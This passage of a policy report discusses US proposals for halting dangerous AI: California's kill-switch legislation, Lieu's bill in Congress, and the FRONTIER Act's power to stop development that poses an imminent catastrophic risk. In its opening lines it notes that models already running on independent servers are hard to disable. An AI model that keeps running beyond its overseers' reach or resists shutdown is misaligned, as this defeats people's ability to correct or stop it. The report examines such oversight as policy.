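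Al Bayan adds that the state's report acknowledges that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable. So California's plan has much the same gap as Lieu's bill in Variant B. But California is unusually well placed to deal with Variant A because many of the leading developers are there. A company might object that California was in effect shutting down a service for the whole country. That argument has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork from other states.

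Newsom said on November 23 that his staff had drafted legislation, and he wants it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators return on December 7, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January if they don't finish in time, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

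The main alternative to Lieu's bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Commerce Secretary halt or limit a developer's work on AI when the developer's conduct creates an "imminent catastrophic risk", and that a developer that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties. Because this power covers development, it might apply to an unreleased model like the one in the July break-in.

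As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in several areas, including incident reporting and outside audits. On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would instead let states keep stricter laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

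Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26. He wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3, and Guthrie has also said he hopes for some AI legislation by then. Any bill that Congress has not passed by that date dies and must be reintroduced. Lieu would then be in a stronger position, because Democrats will hold the House majority in January and have elected him chair of their caucus. The bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In September, Trump dismissed the AI companies' own calls for regulation and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax".
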